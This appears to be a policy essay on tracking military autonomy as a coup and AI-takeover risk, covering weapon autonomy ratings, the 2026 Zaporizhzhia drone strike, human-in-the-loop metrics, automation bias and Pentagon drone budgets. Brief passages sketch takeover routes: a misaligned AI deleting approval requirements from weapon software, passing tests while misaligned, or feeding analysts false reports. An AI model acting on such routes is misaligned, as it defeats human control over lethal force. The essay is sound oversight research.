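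Someone assessing takeover risk should care more about what a weapon can do than about how its crew used it on a particular day. The crew's use matters to a court deciding who was responsible for a death. If a drone waits for approval only because its software makes it wait, a plotter or a misaligned AI with access to the software can remove that requirement. But software can't give the drone a camera it lacks or turn a key in the firing circuit that has to be turned by hand. The most useful rating for takeover risk therefore describes what the hardware would allow if someone hostile had written the code.

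A software update can change a weapon's autonomy rating overnight. Many attack drones already carry a camera and a computer that keeps the drone on course once an operator has marked the target. If the computer is powerful enough, engineers can write software that selects targets itself from a list of object types, and install it on thousands of drones in one evening. The operator no longer chooses the target, but the budget, the factory and the number of drones stay the same. A legislature that expected autonomy to rise slowly and leave three years to respond would get no warning unless someone had already recorded what the hardware allowed.

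The Department of Defense's testing rules account for this. After a software change, testers must check whether the weapon can enter any new operating states, and an autonomous weapon may need new approval if its algorithms or intended targets change enough. An outside tracker can't run those tests but can at least record the date and software version for every rating.

### Filling in the sheet

A tracker can keep one sheet for each weapon, starting with its model, software version and date. The sheet then covers six functions.

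| Function | Question |
|---|---|
| Move | Who steers the weapon, and for which part of the journey? |
| Search | Who decides where to look, and who does the looking? |
| Identify | Who decides what an object is? |
| Select | Who decides that this particular object is the target? |
| Engage | Who starts the attack, and can anyone still stop it? |
| Assess | Who judges whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it? |

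For each function, four ratings are enough: a person does it, a person is in the loop, a person is on the loop, or people are out of the loop. Outsiders usually can't rate a weapon precisely enough to use a ten-level scale. For example, wreckage may show that nobody could have stopped an attack, but it seldom shows whether the computer would have reported afterwards unprompted or only on request. The sheet needs separate ratings for what the weapon can do, how its owners have configured it and how crews use it, wherever these differ.

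The next entry lists the conditions under which the rating holds, such as the type of target, the terrain, whether a radio link is working and how much time an operator has. Huang and colleagues distinguish a machine's nominal level of autonomy from its level at a given moment, which changes with the situation. A drone whose pilot approves every target may continue without him when the enemy jams the signal, so its sheet needs separate lines for a working link and a lost one.

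The entry ends with the evidence and a grade for confidence in it. Test results and readable code deserve the most weight. Wreckage is better evidence of what a weapon can do than of what it did, and the reverse is true of observed behaviour, so the two are best used together. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from a Washington research institute, uses both for the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Ukrainian analysts found a computer able to run AI software but none of the parts that an operator would need to communicate with the drone. On the battlefield, V2Us flew where jamming blocked signals, selected targets independently and used visual markings to coordinate as a group. Sales material deserves the least weight, since contractors tend to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Where there is no evidence for a function,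 the entry should list it as "unknown" rather than assume that a person does it.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) quotes Kateryna Bondar of CSIS calling the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

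Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an independent Russian news site's summary of the New York Times report, lists the evidence. Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that struck the city. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules inside the drones, which are small computers for robots that cost a few hundred dollars. The module in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so experts could examine its code and stored images of terrain.

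| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas and no radio signals | Nobody steered the drone by radio | Some pilots steer drones through a thin optical cable, which needs no antenna either |
| Stored images of terrain | The drone could keep to its course by comparing them with its camera's view | A drone can fly to a fixed point this way without choosing a target |
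| Code naming the types of object to attack | The software could pick out an object such as a propane tank | Whether it did so on this flight |
| Nvidia module | The drone had enough computing power for these tasks | Plenty of machines under close human control carry the same module |

Together, these findings are strong evidence that nobody controlled the drone in flight. The only obvious alternative is that an operator controlled it through an optical cable, but investigators examining the wreckage would probably have noticed the spool. Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions one.

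The evidence that the drone chose its own target is weaker. According to the Ukrainian account, operators programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software was to pick out the propane tanks near the end of the flight. But The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached the tanks. It may have recognised them and been heading for them, or it may still have been flying towards a programmed point. Only a flight log could show which, because the code shows only what the designers intended.

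Most of the evidence also comes from one side in a war. New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two of the Russian drones and photographed the module inside each, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that both were Jetson Orins. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The independent confirmation therefore covers only the type of hardware, and the findings about the code come from the Ukrainian experts. Their account is plausible, since Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the attack and says Russia had been testing such drones over the city since May. Ukraine's forces are also testing AI in Crimea that selects targets independently, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister.

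The strike can be classified in two ways under Directive 3000.09, which doesn't bind Russia but provides a useful test. If the target was the petrol station, a person selected it and the software only chose where to hit it, so the drone was semi-autonomous. If the target was a propane tank, the person supplied an area and a class of objects, which isn't a specific target group, so the drone was autonomous. The second reading seems better. Meduza notes that armies had so far used machine vision on a large scale only to stay locked on a target that an operator had already chosen, and no operator had chosen any of these tanks. Either way, the rating sheet can record that a person chose the place and software was to choose the object.

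### A ship's gun and an attack drone

The American Phalanx, a 20 mm weapon with its own radar that entered service around 1980, is one of the best-known automatic defence guns on warships. In automatic mode it searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, judges them by speed and course, fires, checks the result and turns to the next target. It fits a category in the Department of Defense's directive for operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The table compares a gun of this type with the Zaporizhzhia drone as the Ukrainian experts describe it.

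| Function | Gun in automatic mode | Drone on 6 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Person: sailors steer the ship, though the gun aims itself | Out of the loop after launch |
| Search | On the loop | Out of the loop, near a place that a person chose |
| Identify | On the loop, by speed and course | Out of the loop, by trained image recognition |
| Select | On the loop, but out of it against fast missiles | Person for the petrol station, out of the loop for the object |
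| Engage | On the loop, but out of it against fast missiles | Out of the loop |
| Assess | On the loop | None: the drone destroys itself |
| Confidence | High, after decades of public use | High that nobody steered it, low that it completed a selection |

The gun's autonomy rating depends on the incoming threat. Its range is about 1.5 kilometres, and a missile at twice the speed of sound covers that distance in just over two seconds. Sailors can switch the gun off beforehand, but once such an attack has begun, nobody has time to judge the target and intervene.

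If a tracker kept only the highest level on each sheet, the gun and the drone would tie, since both reach "out of the loop". If the drone were the more common kind, whose operator marks the target, the gun would rank higher, because under the Pentagon's categories the gun is autonomous and that drone is semi-autonomous. Both results are misleading about the risk of takeover. The gun can't leave its ship, and its designers built it to hit fast objects in the air nearby. It holds about 1,550 rounds and fires up to 75 a second, so sailors have to reload it after about 20 seconds of firing. An intruder who switched on every such gun in a navy could cause a disaster by shooting down friendly aircraft, but that would not bring him closer to governing a country.

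The drone flies to whatever location in a city someone has programmed into it. Its makers trained it to recognize propane tanks, and they could train the next version to recognize police vehicles or army trucks. A few thousand of these drones could threaten barracks whose soldiers refused to join a coup. They would be poor at the other tasks in a coup, because a drone that blows itself up can't guard a ministry or arrest anyone. This drone also couldn't get around a building, and people still have to prepare and launch it. But unlike the gun, it could replace some of the soldiers a plotter would otherwise have to persuade.

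Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a two-part test that separates the weapons more sensibly. It calls for extra oversight if a weapon needs machine learning to work and if that machine learning contributes to decisions about lethal force. The drone meets both conditions, and a gun that follows fixed rules about speed and course meets neither. But the researchers worry mainly that machine learning can fail unpredictably, and a plotter might well prefer a simple, reliable weapon. The sheet for takeover risk therefore needs a few entries unrelated to autonomy: where the weapon can go, what it can attack, how many exist and who can change its targets.

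The Zaporizhzhia drone has no antenna, so an intruder can't take control of it by radio in flight, and an officer who changes his mind can't recall it. Whoever loads the destination, images and code before launch has complete control over what it will attack. If one office prepares those files for every drone in the force, that office matters more to a plotter than the launch crews do.

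## Measuring the share of military functions with a person deciding

An attack drone can't overthrow a government by itself. Someone or something has to find the targets, choose among them, pass on orders, deliver fuel and guard government buildings afterwards. In a conventional army, people at each of these steps can refuse. To measure how many of those chances to refuse remain, a tracker has to rate functions across the whole force instead of single weapons.

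### An inventory of functions

Most military functions mix human and machine work, so the inventory should rate the main decision in each.

| Function | Decision to rate | What a person could refuse to do |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | What does the evidence show? | Sign a report they know to be false |
| Target selection | Who or what goes on the target list? | List a parliament or a protest march |
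| Engagement | Does this attack go ahead now? | Fire |
| Command | Which units do what? | Issue or pass on an unlawful order |
| Logistics | Who gets fuel, ammunition and spare parts? | Supply units that have joined a coup |
| Communications | Whose messages get through? | Cut off loyal commanders |
| Guarding | Who may enter a building or base? | Keep elected officials out of their offices |

For each decision, the tracker records whether people are in, on or out of the loop, or marks this as unknown to outsiders. Autonomy ratings of individual weapons mostly inform the engagement row.

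The six survey scenarios in *Beyond Killer Robots* also separate lethal uses from non-lethal ones, which suggests that a tracker should do the same. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least public support in all nine countries, so governments have a reason to present lethal functions as under human control, and a tracker should check those claims most carefully. But lethality is a poor guide to the risk of a coup, because software that cuts loyal commanders off from their troops could decide the outcome without killing anyone.

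Public evidence often shows that a military function uses AI but not who makes the decisions. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that an internal Pentagon memo hinted at the use of Anthropic's AI in nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Because the AI could be doing anything from summarising maintenance manuals to recommending launches, the right entry for these functions is "AI present, decision unknown".

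The inventory also needs to record how many people make each decision. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, an AI platform for finding and managing targets. Using Maven, 20 people performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. People are in the loop in both cases, but the newer arrangement has about a hundredth as many who could object, leak information or walk out.

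### Choosing the denominator

The share with a person deciding could be a share of functions, weapons, attacks or munitions. For example, a hypothetical force has 900 howitzers, whose crews decide on every attack, and 100 launchers for drones that choose their own targets. In one month of war, the howitzers together carry out 500 attacks, firing 20 shells in each. Each launcher launches 20 drones, and each drone attacks one target. People make the decisions in the six functions other than engagement.

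| Denominator | Person decides | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed systems | 900 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Functions | 6 | 7 | 86% |
| Munitions fired | 10,000 | 12,000 | 83% |
| Engagements | 500 | 2,500 | 20% |

The defence minister could truthfully say that people control 90% of the force's weapons, while a critic could cite the 80% of attacks in which machines choose the target.

The share of engagements is the best guide to who decides in practice, but an army at peace has no engagements to count. The share of munitions is a worse measure because it gives too much weight to guns that fire many cheap rounds, such as the automatic ship's gun described earlier, which can fire 150 rounds at one missile in two seconds. The share of armed systems is more useful for judging the risk of a coup, since a plotter could use launchers that had stood idle all year. Anyone tracking these measures should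 report the shares of systems and engagements separately, and be suspicious of any official percentage given without a denominator.

Another problem with the share of functions is that a higher share doesn't always make a coup easier to stop, because a coup needs several functions to work at once. An army in which machines decided everything except engagement would score only one in seven, yet its gunners could still stop a coup by refusing to fire. If machines handled only target selection, command and engagement, the army would score four in seven, but stopping a coup would depend on drivers, signallers and guards working out what was happening and reacting within hours. Drivers could refuse to deliver fuel, but that wouldn't help if the coup was over before the tanks ran out.

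So the tracker should keep the inventory as a table and ask which refusals would come in time to matter.

### Formal and effective decisions

A person decides formally if the rules require their approval, and effectively if their judgement can change what happens. *Beyond Killer Robots* lists four requirements for deciding effectively: the person must understand what the system is doing, monitor it in real time, be able to step in, and be answerable for the result. The distinction also complicates proposals for a legal minimum of human involvement, because a law can require a person to approve a decision much more easily than it can require them to think about it.

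Four measurements help to tell the two apart. The simplest is the number of seconds a person spends on each approval. Outsiders can sometimes calculate an upper limit for the average:

**Seconds per approval ≤ approvers on duty × 86,400 ÷ targets approved per day**

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. Suppose ten officers were on duty around the clock and approved every target (both assumptions are invented). Each target could then get at most about 14 minutes of one officer's time before the change and just under three minutes after it.

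Dividing the duration of an attack by the number of targets hit doesn't show how long people spent on each approval if they approved targets before the attack began. According to Air Force Times, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, but planners may have approved many of those targets weeks in advance.

An army can use the time that faster software saves to handle more targets or to think longer about each one. In Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), a Pentagon official describes the aim as finding targets more quickly and so speeding up strikes, while officials at US Special Operations Command talk about giving troops more time to focus. The number of seconds spent on each approval would show how an army was using the time it saved.

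The rate of refusals is harder to interpret. If approvers never refuse, the machine may be very accurate or the approvers may not be checking its recommendations. Even a refusal rate that matches the system's error rate doesn't show that approvers are catching the errors. If a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong, an officer who refuses 100 at random will catch only about ten of the errors. A better test is to insert known errors into the queue during exercises and count how many the approvers stop.

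People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. Takeover risk, however, depends on whether people can still overrule the machine, even if they sometimes do so wrongly.

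The more machines an operator supervises, the less attention he can give each one. If each drone asks for approval every ten minutes and a proper check takes 30 seconds, one operator can handle at most 20 drones, with no time left for anything else. With 40 drones, he has to spend half as long on each check or let requests wait. If the drones attack unless he objects, the waiting requests go ahead without him, so he is formally on the loop but does not actually supervise a large part of the force.

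The last measurement is whether the person has any information the machine lacks. An officer who sees only the machine's recommendation and reasons can check them for consistency, but has little chance of noticing if they are false.

A missile strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school in late February 2026 shows that the information can exist without reaching the person who needs it. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the investigation found that the targeting process had missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying the site as a school, and that military systems weren't connected to one another. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blame humans. For the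 inventory, whose fault it was matters less than the fact that the target list lacked information an analyst had written down. When Air Force Times wrote about the strike, officials had still not said whether anyone verified the target beforehand.

### A test of West Point cadets

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. If soldiers are strongly prone to it, having a person formally make the decision provides little check on the machine. Kahn and colleagues provide what they call the first direct experimental evidence on this bias from a military population.

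In May 2025, researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same test in 2022. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then heard a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

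In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time (20 of 516), compared with 9.0% for the public (143 of 1,592). These totals include rounds in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The second pair is the relevant one for a tracker because it estimates how often a person fails to stop a machine's mistake.

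The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which would suggest that distrust is a much bigger problem than excessive trust. This figure is doubtful because the researchers seem to have included rounds in which the AI merely agreed with the participant. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice in total, close to the 1,592 that the researchers counted. If so, participants who were right and kept their answer after the AI agreed would have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

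It isn't clear that military training explains the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't definitively prove that it does. The cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, while the public identified 52%, which is close to chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is another possible explanation.

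The result is even weaker evidence about combat. The cadets were volunteers taking a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit, and they were in no danger. They also gave their own answer before hearing the AI's, whereas the user of a targeting system may see the machine's suggestion first and never form an independent view.

The AI in the test was also wrong about half the time. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of this kind when a machine is consistently accurate, presumably because they stop checking. In a Wharton business school study described by Defense One (2026), people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and sometimes relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. Officers who had used a good system for months might therefore do much worse than the cadets did in 12 minutes.

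The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly been tested extensively (8.5% against 4.6%). That is sensible if the tests are good, but a misaligned AI that behaved well in every test would earn the same trust.

The experiment also doesn't measure the kind of refusal that would stop a coup. Whether a soldier can spot a mislabelled aircraft may not predict whether they would refuse an unlawful order, such as one to fire on a crowd. An army could test this directly by including unlawful orders in exercises and recording who objects.

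### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known figure for how long people take to approve strikes in a real war concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspects early in the war, and that the army knew that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male.

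The Israeli military replied that it did not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and military directives. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, also think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders accepted.

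The military's reply describes what analysts are supposed to do, while the officers described what they said happened. Both could be true, since a rule requiring an independent examination doesn't guarantee that one takes place. The public has only anonymous testimony and an official denial. A log showing when each officer opened and approved each file would settle much of the dispute. Until someone releases one, a tracker should record the 20-second figure as a disputed report, not a measurement.

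Kahn and colleagues' preferred explanation wouldn't necessarily be more reassuring. If a commander sets the system's confidence threshold in advance, that one decision can replace thousands of separate judgements. The inventory should then list the person who sets the threshold as the one who decides, and record who can change it.

If the 20-second figure is correct, approving targets this way would also take few people. At that speed, one officer could approve 37,000 targets in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. The army didn't strike everyone on the list, and a real operation would involve many more people in other roles. But a plotter who needed formal human approval for every attack could get it from one willing officer.

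### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed on 18 September that the report was false and that AI had helped to produce it. The story describes how the military "swung into action" with plans to intercept the ship.

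Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like any other report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

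CNN relied on four unnamed people, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Accounts also differ on who caught the mistake. Schuler credits officials who examined the evidence, but The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a Special Operations Command analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. It would be useful to know which is right, because an independent check might work again, whereas a correction by the report's own author depends on that person having second thoughts.

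By the formal indicator, people were in the loop throughout. An analyst issued the report, officers planned the interception, and troops would have carried out the boarding. The share of intelligence, command and engagement functions with a person deciding was 100% both before and after the incident. The indicator is measuring the wrong thing, because it did not change when a false claim from a chatbot sent armed troops towards a Chinese ship.

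The effective indicator would have done better, but only if it covered what each person knew, because everyone who acted on the report depended on the same chatbot answer. Suppose three officials each have an even chance of noticing a false claim. If all three miss it, the form will show three human approvals, whether they examined separate evidence or read the same polished report. With separate evidence, the claim gets past all three one time in eight. With the same report, they will tend to make the same mistake, and in the worst case the claim gets through half the time.

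A tracker using this measure should have rated intelligence as only formally under human control wherever analysts could issue a chatbot's findings without an independent check. Outsiders could not have known how widespread that was. CNN found that parts of the US military and intelligence services use different AI tools under different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. Even after the incident, the tracker's entry for the whole force should be "varies, extent unknown".

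People did stop the operation, which is good evidence that a human check can still work late in the process. But boarding a Chinese ship over nuclear components is an unusually alarming decision, and people might not have double-checked a routine target. The case also suggests how AI could be misused without autonomous weapons. A misaligned AI, or a plotter who controlled what the AI told analysts, could supply a false report and rely on people to follow the resulting orders.

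### What armies publish

The Pentagon publishes rules and strategies for military AI, but it has not published how people actually share decisions with these systems. Its January strategy calls for an "AI-first" force that uses AI from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources who confirmed that US forces used Claude in the attack on Iran, but the Pentagon had not said exactly how.

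No military appears to publish any of the four measurements routinely, or the share of its functions or engagements in which a person decides.

| Measure | Best public evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per approval | About 20 seconds for Lavender, disputed | Unnamed Israeli officers |
| Refusals of wrong advice | Cadets failed to stop about 8% of AI errors | A survey experiment, not combat |
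| Machines per operator | No regular figures for forces in the field | – |
| Independent information | The school strike and the Chinese ship | Journalists, after something had gone wrong |

An army could release approval times and the results of planted-error tests without naming targets or units. It would first have to collect this data, so a legislature could begin by asking whether it does.

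## Estimating the uncrewed share of a force from budgets and purchases

Armies seldom publish who makes the decisions in their operations, but the United States publishes detailed records of its military purchases. Analysts can use these budget documents to estimate what share of the force, by spending, units or firepower, is uncrewed. Changes in this share show how quickly an army is acquiring machines that could one day operate without people.

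### Reading the budget books

Each year the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, sends Congress a budget request for the fiscal year that starts in October. Procurement money pays for finished equipment, upgrades and the first spare parts, while research money pays for prototypes, software and tests. The request itemises procurement in a list called the P-1 and research in one called the R-1, and each line has a name, a cost and sometimes a quantity. The request for fiscal year 2027 has 845 procurement lines and 1,036 research lines (Department of Defense, 2026). The armed services explain what each line is for in their justification books. The easiest place to start is *Program Acquisition Cost by Weapon System*, an annual book that combines both kinds of money for the largest programmes.

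These lists leave out pay and most running costs. They may also miss very cheap drones. Procurement money covers equipment that costs more than $350,000 or that a central office manages, so a brigade that buys its own quadcopters may pay for them from operating funds.

An amount in a budget book can be at any of several stages.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Requested | The administration has asked for the money |
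| Authorised | Congress has approved the programme but not provided money |
| Appropriated | Congress has provided the money |
| Obligated | The department has committed the money, usually by signing a contract |
| Delivered | The armed forces have the equipment |

Amounts can go up as well as down between budget stages. For 2025 the administration requested $310.7 billion for procurement and research together, Congress appropriated $315.8 billion, and later changes brought the total to $329.9 billion.

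Some weapons money also arrives outside the regular budget. In 2025 Congress provided about $152 billion for defence through a reconciliation law, a type of budget law that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Department of War's *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026) lists this money in a separate column. For 2026 the Army's line for small drones has $426 million in the regular column and $300 million in the reconciliation column, so anyone who reads only the regular column will miss 41% of the total.

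Supplemental requests, which cover unplanned costs such as wars, create the opposite problem, because a tracker who adds them to the regular budget might count the same weapons twice. In June 2026 the White House asked for extra money for the war with Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) reports that such a request could include weapons that are also in the 2027 budget.

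### The totals for 2026 and 2027

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. Together they make $74.2 billion, or 5.1% of the $1.45 trillion request. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure, apparently because it includes another $1 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the small office that would receive the drone dominance money. That office had $225.9 million in 2026.

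The best available comparison for 2026 as a whole comes from ExecutiveGov, a government contracting news site, which reports that the request would triple spending on drones and counter-drone technology. That implies spending of about $25 billion in 2026.

The $53.6 billion depends on Congress passing another reconciliation law. The Congressional Research Service notes that by 3 September 2026 Congress had enacted neither that law nor the regular defence budget. The House and the relevant committees had supported the office's regular $1 billion, although the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to restrict the office's funds until the Pentagon submitted reports required by earlier laws.

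Most of the $53.6 billion would not buy drones. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides it as follows.

| Purpose | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Defending against other people's drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying autonomous forces, including leased sites and containers | 13.5 |
| Control software and interfaces | 4.5 |
| Operators, planners, exercises and upkeep | 4.3 |

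The weapons book's five entries for uncrewed aircraft and one for uncrewed ships add up to $2.9 billion in 2025, $6.5 billion in 2026 and $6.2 billion in 2027. Spending on these programmes would therefore fall by about 5% in 2027, while the headline total would triple. All of the growth is in the new fund, whose further details are classified.

### Classifying the lines

Two studies from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, are the model for this kind of count. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) used the services' justification books for fiscal year 2020 to identify research on autonomy and AI. It found that most AI research was also about autonomy, especially in uncrewed vehicles, and that most of the programmes didn't mention safety or security attributes such as reliability.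 A count based on the names of budget lines couldn't have shown either of these things.

CSET covered only basic, applied and advanced research, the earliest stages of development. Its method is therefore useful for early warning, but it is a poor way to estimate what an army will soon have. In the 2027 request, those stages account for $25.7 billion, or 3.4% of the money for procurement and research. Konaev and colleagues also warned that many of the projects would never come to fruition. A tracker should also apply CSET's close reading to procurement and late-stage research.

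The Pentagon's own categories don't separate out all spending on uncrewed systems. The weapons book lists $2.1 billion for 2027 under "Unmanned ISR" (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). The Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside fighters, would cost $2.6 billion by itself, so at least some uncrewed aircraft must be in other categories.

A tracker needs fixed rules for cases that are hard to classify, and munitions are the most important. A cruise missile has nobody aboard, and the Pentagon wants $95 billion for missiles and munitions in 2027, more than its total for drones and counter-drone technology. Counting all of that money as uncrewed would make the uncrewed share look much larger without any change in what the armed forces do. A reasonable rule is to count a munition as an uncrewed vehicle only if it can circle or search for a target after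 launch.

Other budget lines mix crewed and uncrewed equipment. For example, the Senate committee added money for developing uncrewed ground vehicles to the line for the XM30, the Army's planned infantry fighting vehicle. If the justification book gives separate amounts, the tracker can split the line. Otherwise, it should count the whole line as crewed in a low estimate and as uncrewed in a high one.

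Counter-drone weapons and supply depots should be counted separately, since neither adds directly to the uncrewed force. Without them and the money for software and operators, the drone dominance fund falls from $53.6 billion to $16.9 billion. The request includes another $20.6 billion for other systems, but part of that is also for counter-drone work, so the total is at most $37.5 billion, or 2.6% of the whole request. That is about half the share implied by the Pentagon's headline total.

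### Three shares from the same purchases

Four lines from the 2026 budget show how much the choice of measure matters. Two are for crewed aircraft, the F-35 fighter jet and the Skyraider II light attack aircraft. The other two are for the Gray Eagle, a large armed drone, and the Army's small drones.

The P-1 gives no quantity for the small drones, so the tracker estimates it by dividing the money by a price. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts the price of the Switchblade, an American attack drone, at roughly $100,000. The table uses that price and assumes that all the money in the budget line buys armed drones with two-kilogram warheads, which is generous because many small drones carry only cameras. Firepower is the approximate weight of weapons that all the aircraft in a line could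 carry on one flight.

| Line in 2026 | Million dollars | Aircraft | Weapons, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 (crewed) | 13,233 | 47 | 376 |
| Skyraider II (crewed) | 149 | 6 | 16 |
| Gray Eagle (uncrewed) | 308 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Army small drones (uncrewed) | 726 | 7,260 | 14.5 |
| **Uncrewed share** | **7%** | **99%** | **4%** |

A newspaper could truthfully report that 99% of these aircraft are drones, and a general could reply that drones carry 4% of the weapons.

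The share of firepower is the least stable of the three, and can vary widely under the same budget lines. Steckler says most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. At $1,000 each, the Army's money would buy 726,000 drones, and the uncrewed share of firepower would rise from 4% to 79%. But each small drone can attack only once, so if the other aircraft each flew ten missions, the share would fall to 27%.

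Leaving out budget lines without quantities can also understate the uncrewed share. In the Congressional Research Service table of aircraft for 2027, the lines with quantities add up to 205 crewed aircraft and 8 uncrewed ones, so 4% are uncrewed. The table gives no number for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft and has no row for small drones. A tracker could estimate the number of Collaborative Combat Aircraft from their price. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* reports that a former Air Force secretary hoped each would cost $30 million or less. A billion dollars would then buy at least 33, enough to raise the uncrewed share from 4% to 17%.

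The number of armed machines is probably more useful for assessing the risk of a coup than the weight of their weapons, because an F-35's bombs are of little use for controlling a capital. Spending is better for comparing one year with the next, because every budget line has a cost.

### From money to machines

Budgets are a leading indicator because contracts, production and testing take years. The Navy awarded a contract for the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012. It flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided to get rid of it in 2024. An estimate based on the 2012 contract would have counted the helicopter seven years too early and missed how briefly the Navy would use it.

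Replicator is the best-known recent case of a plan that missed its target. The Biden administration launched it in 2023 to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds, most of them Switchblades.

Replicator had no budget line of its own, so its name did not appear in the P-1 and it was hard to follow from outside. It used money the armed services already had, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, presented as a way to avoid new bureaucracy. Two officials who worked on the programme told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major reason for the result. The team had to use the services' existing contracts, a committee drawn from the services chose the aircraft, and responsibility for the Switchblade was split between an office for aircraft and an office for munitions. The Defense Autonomous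 Warfare Group has since absorbed Replicator, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

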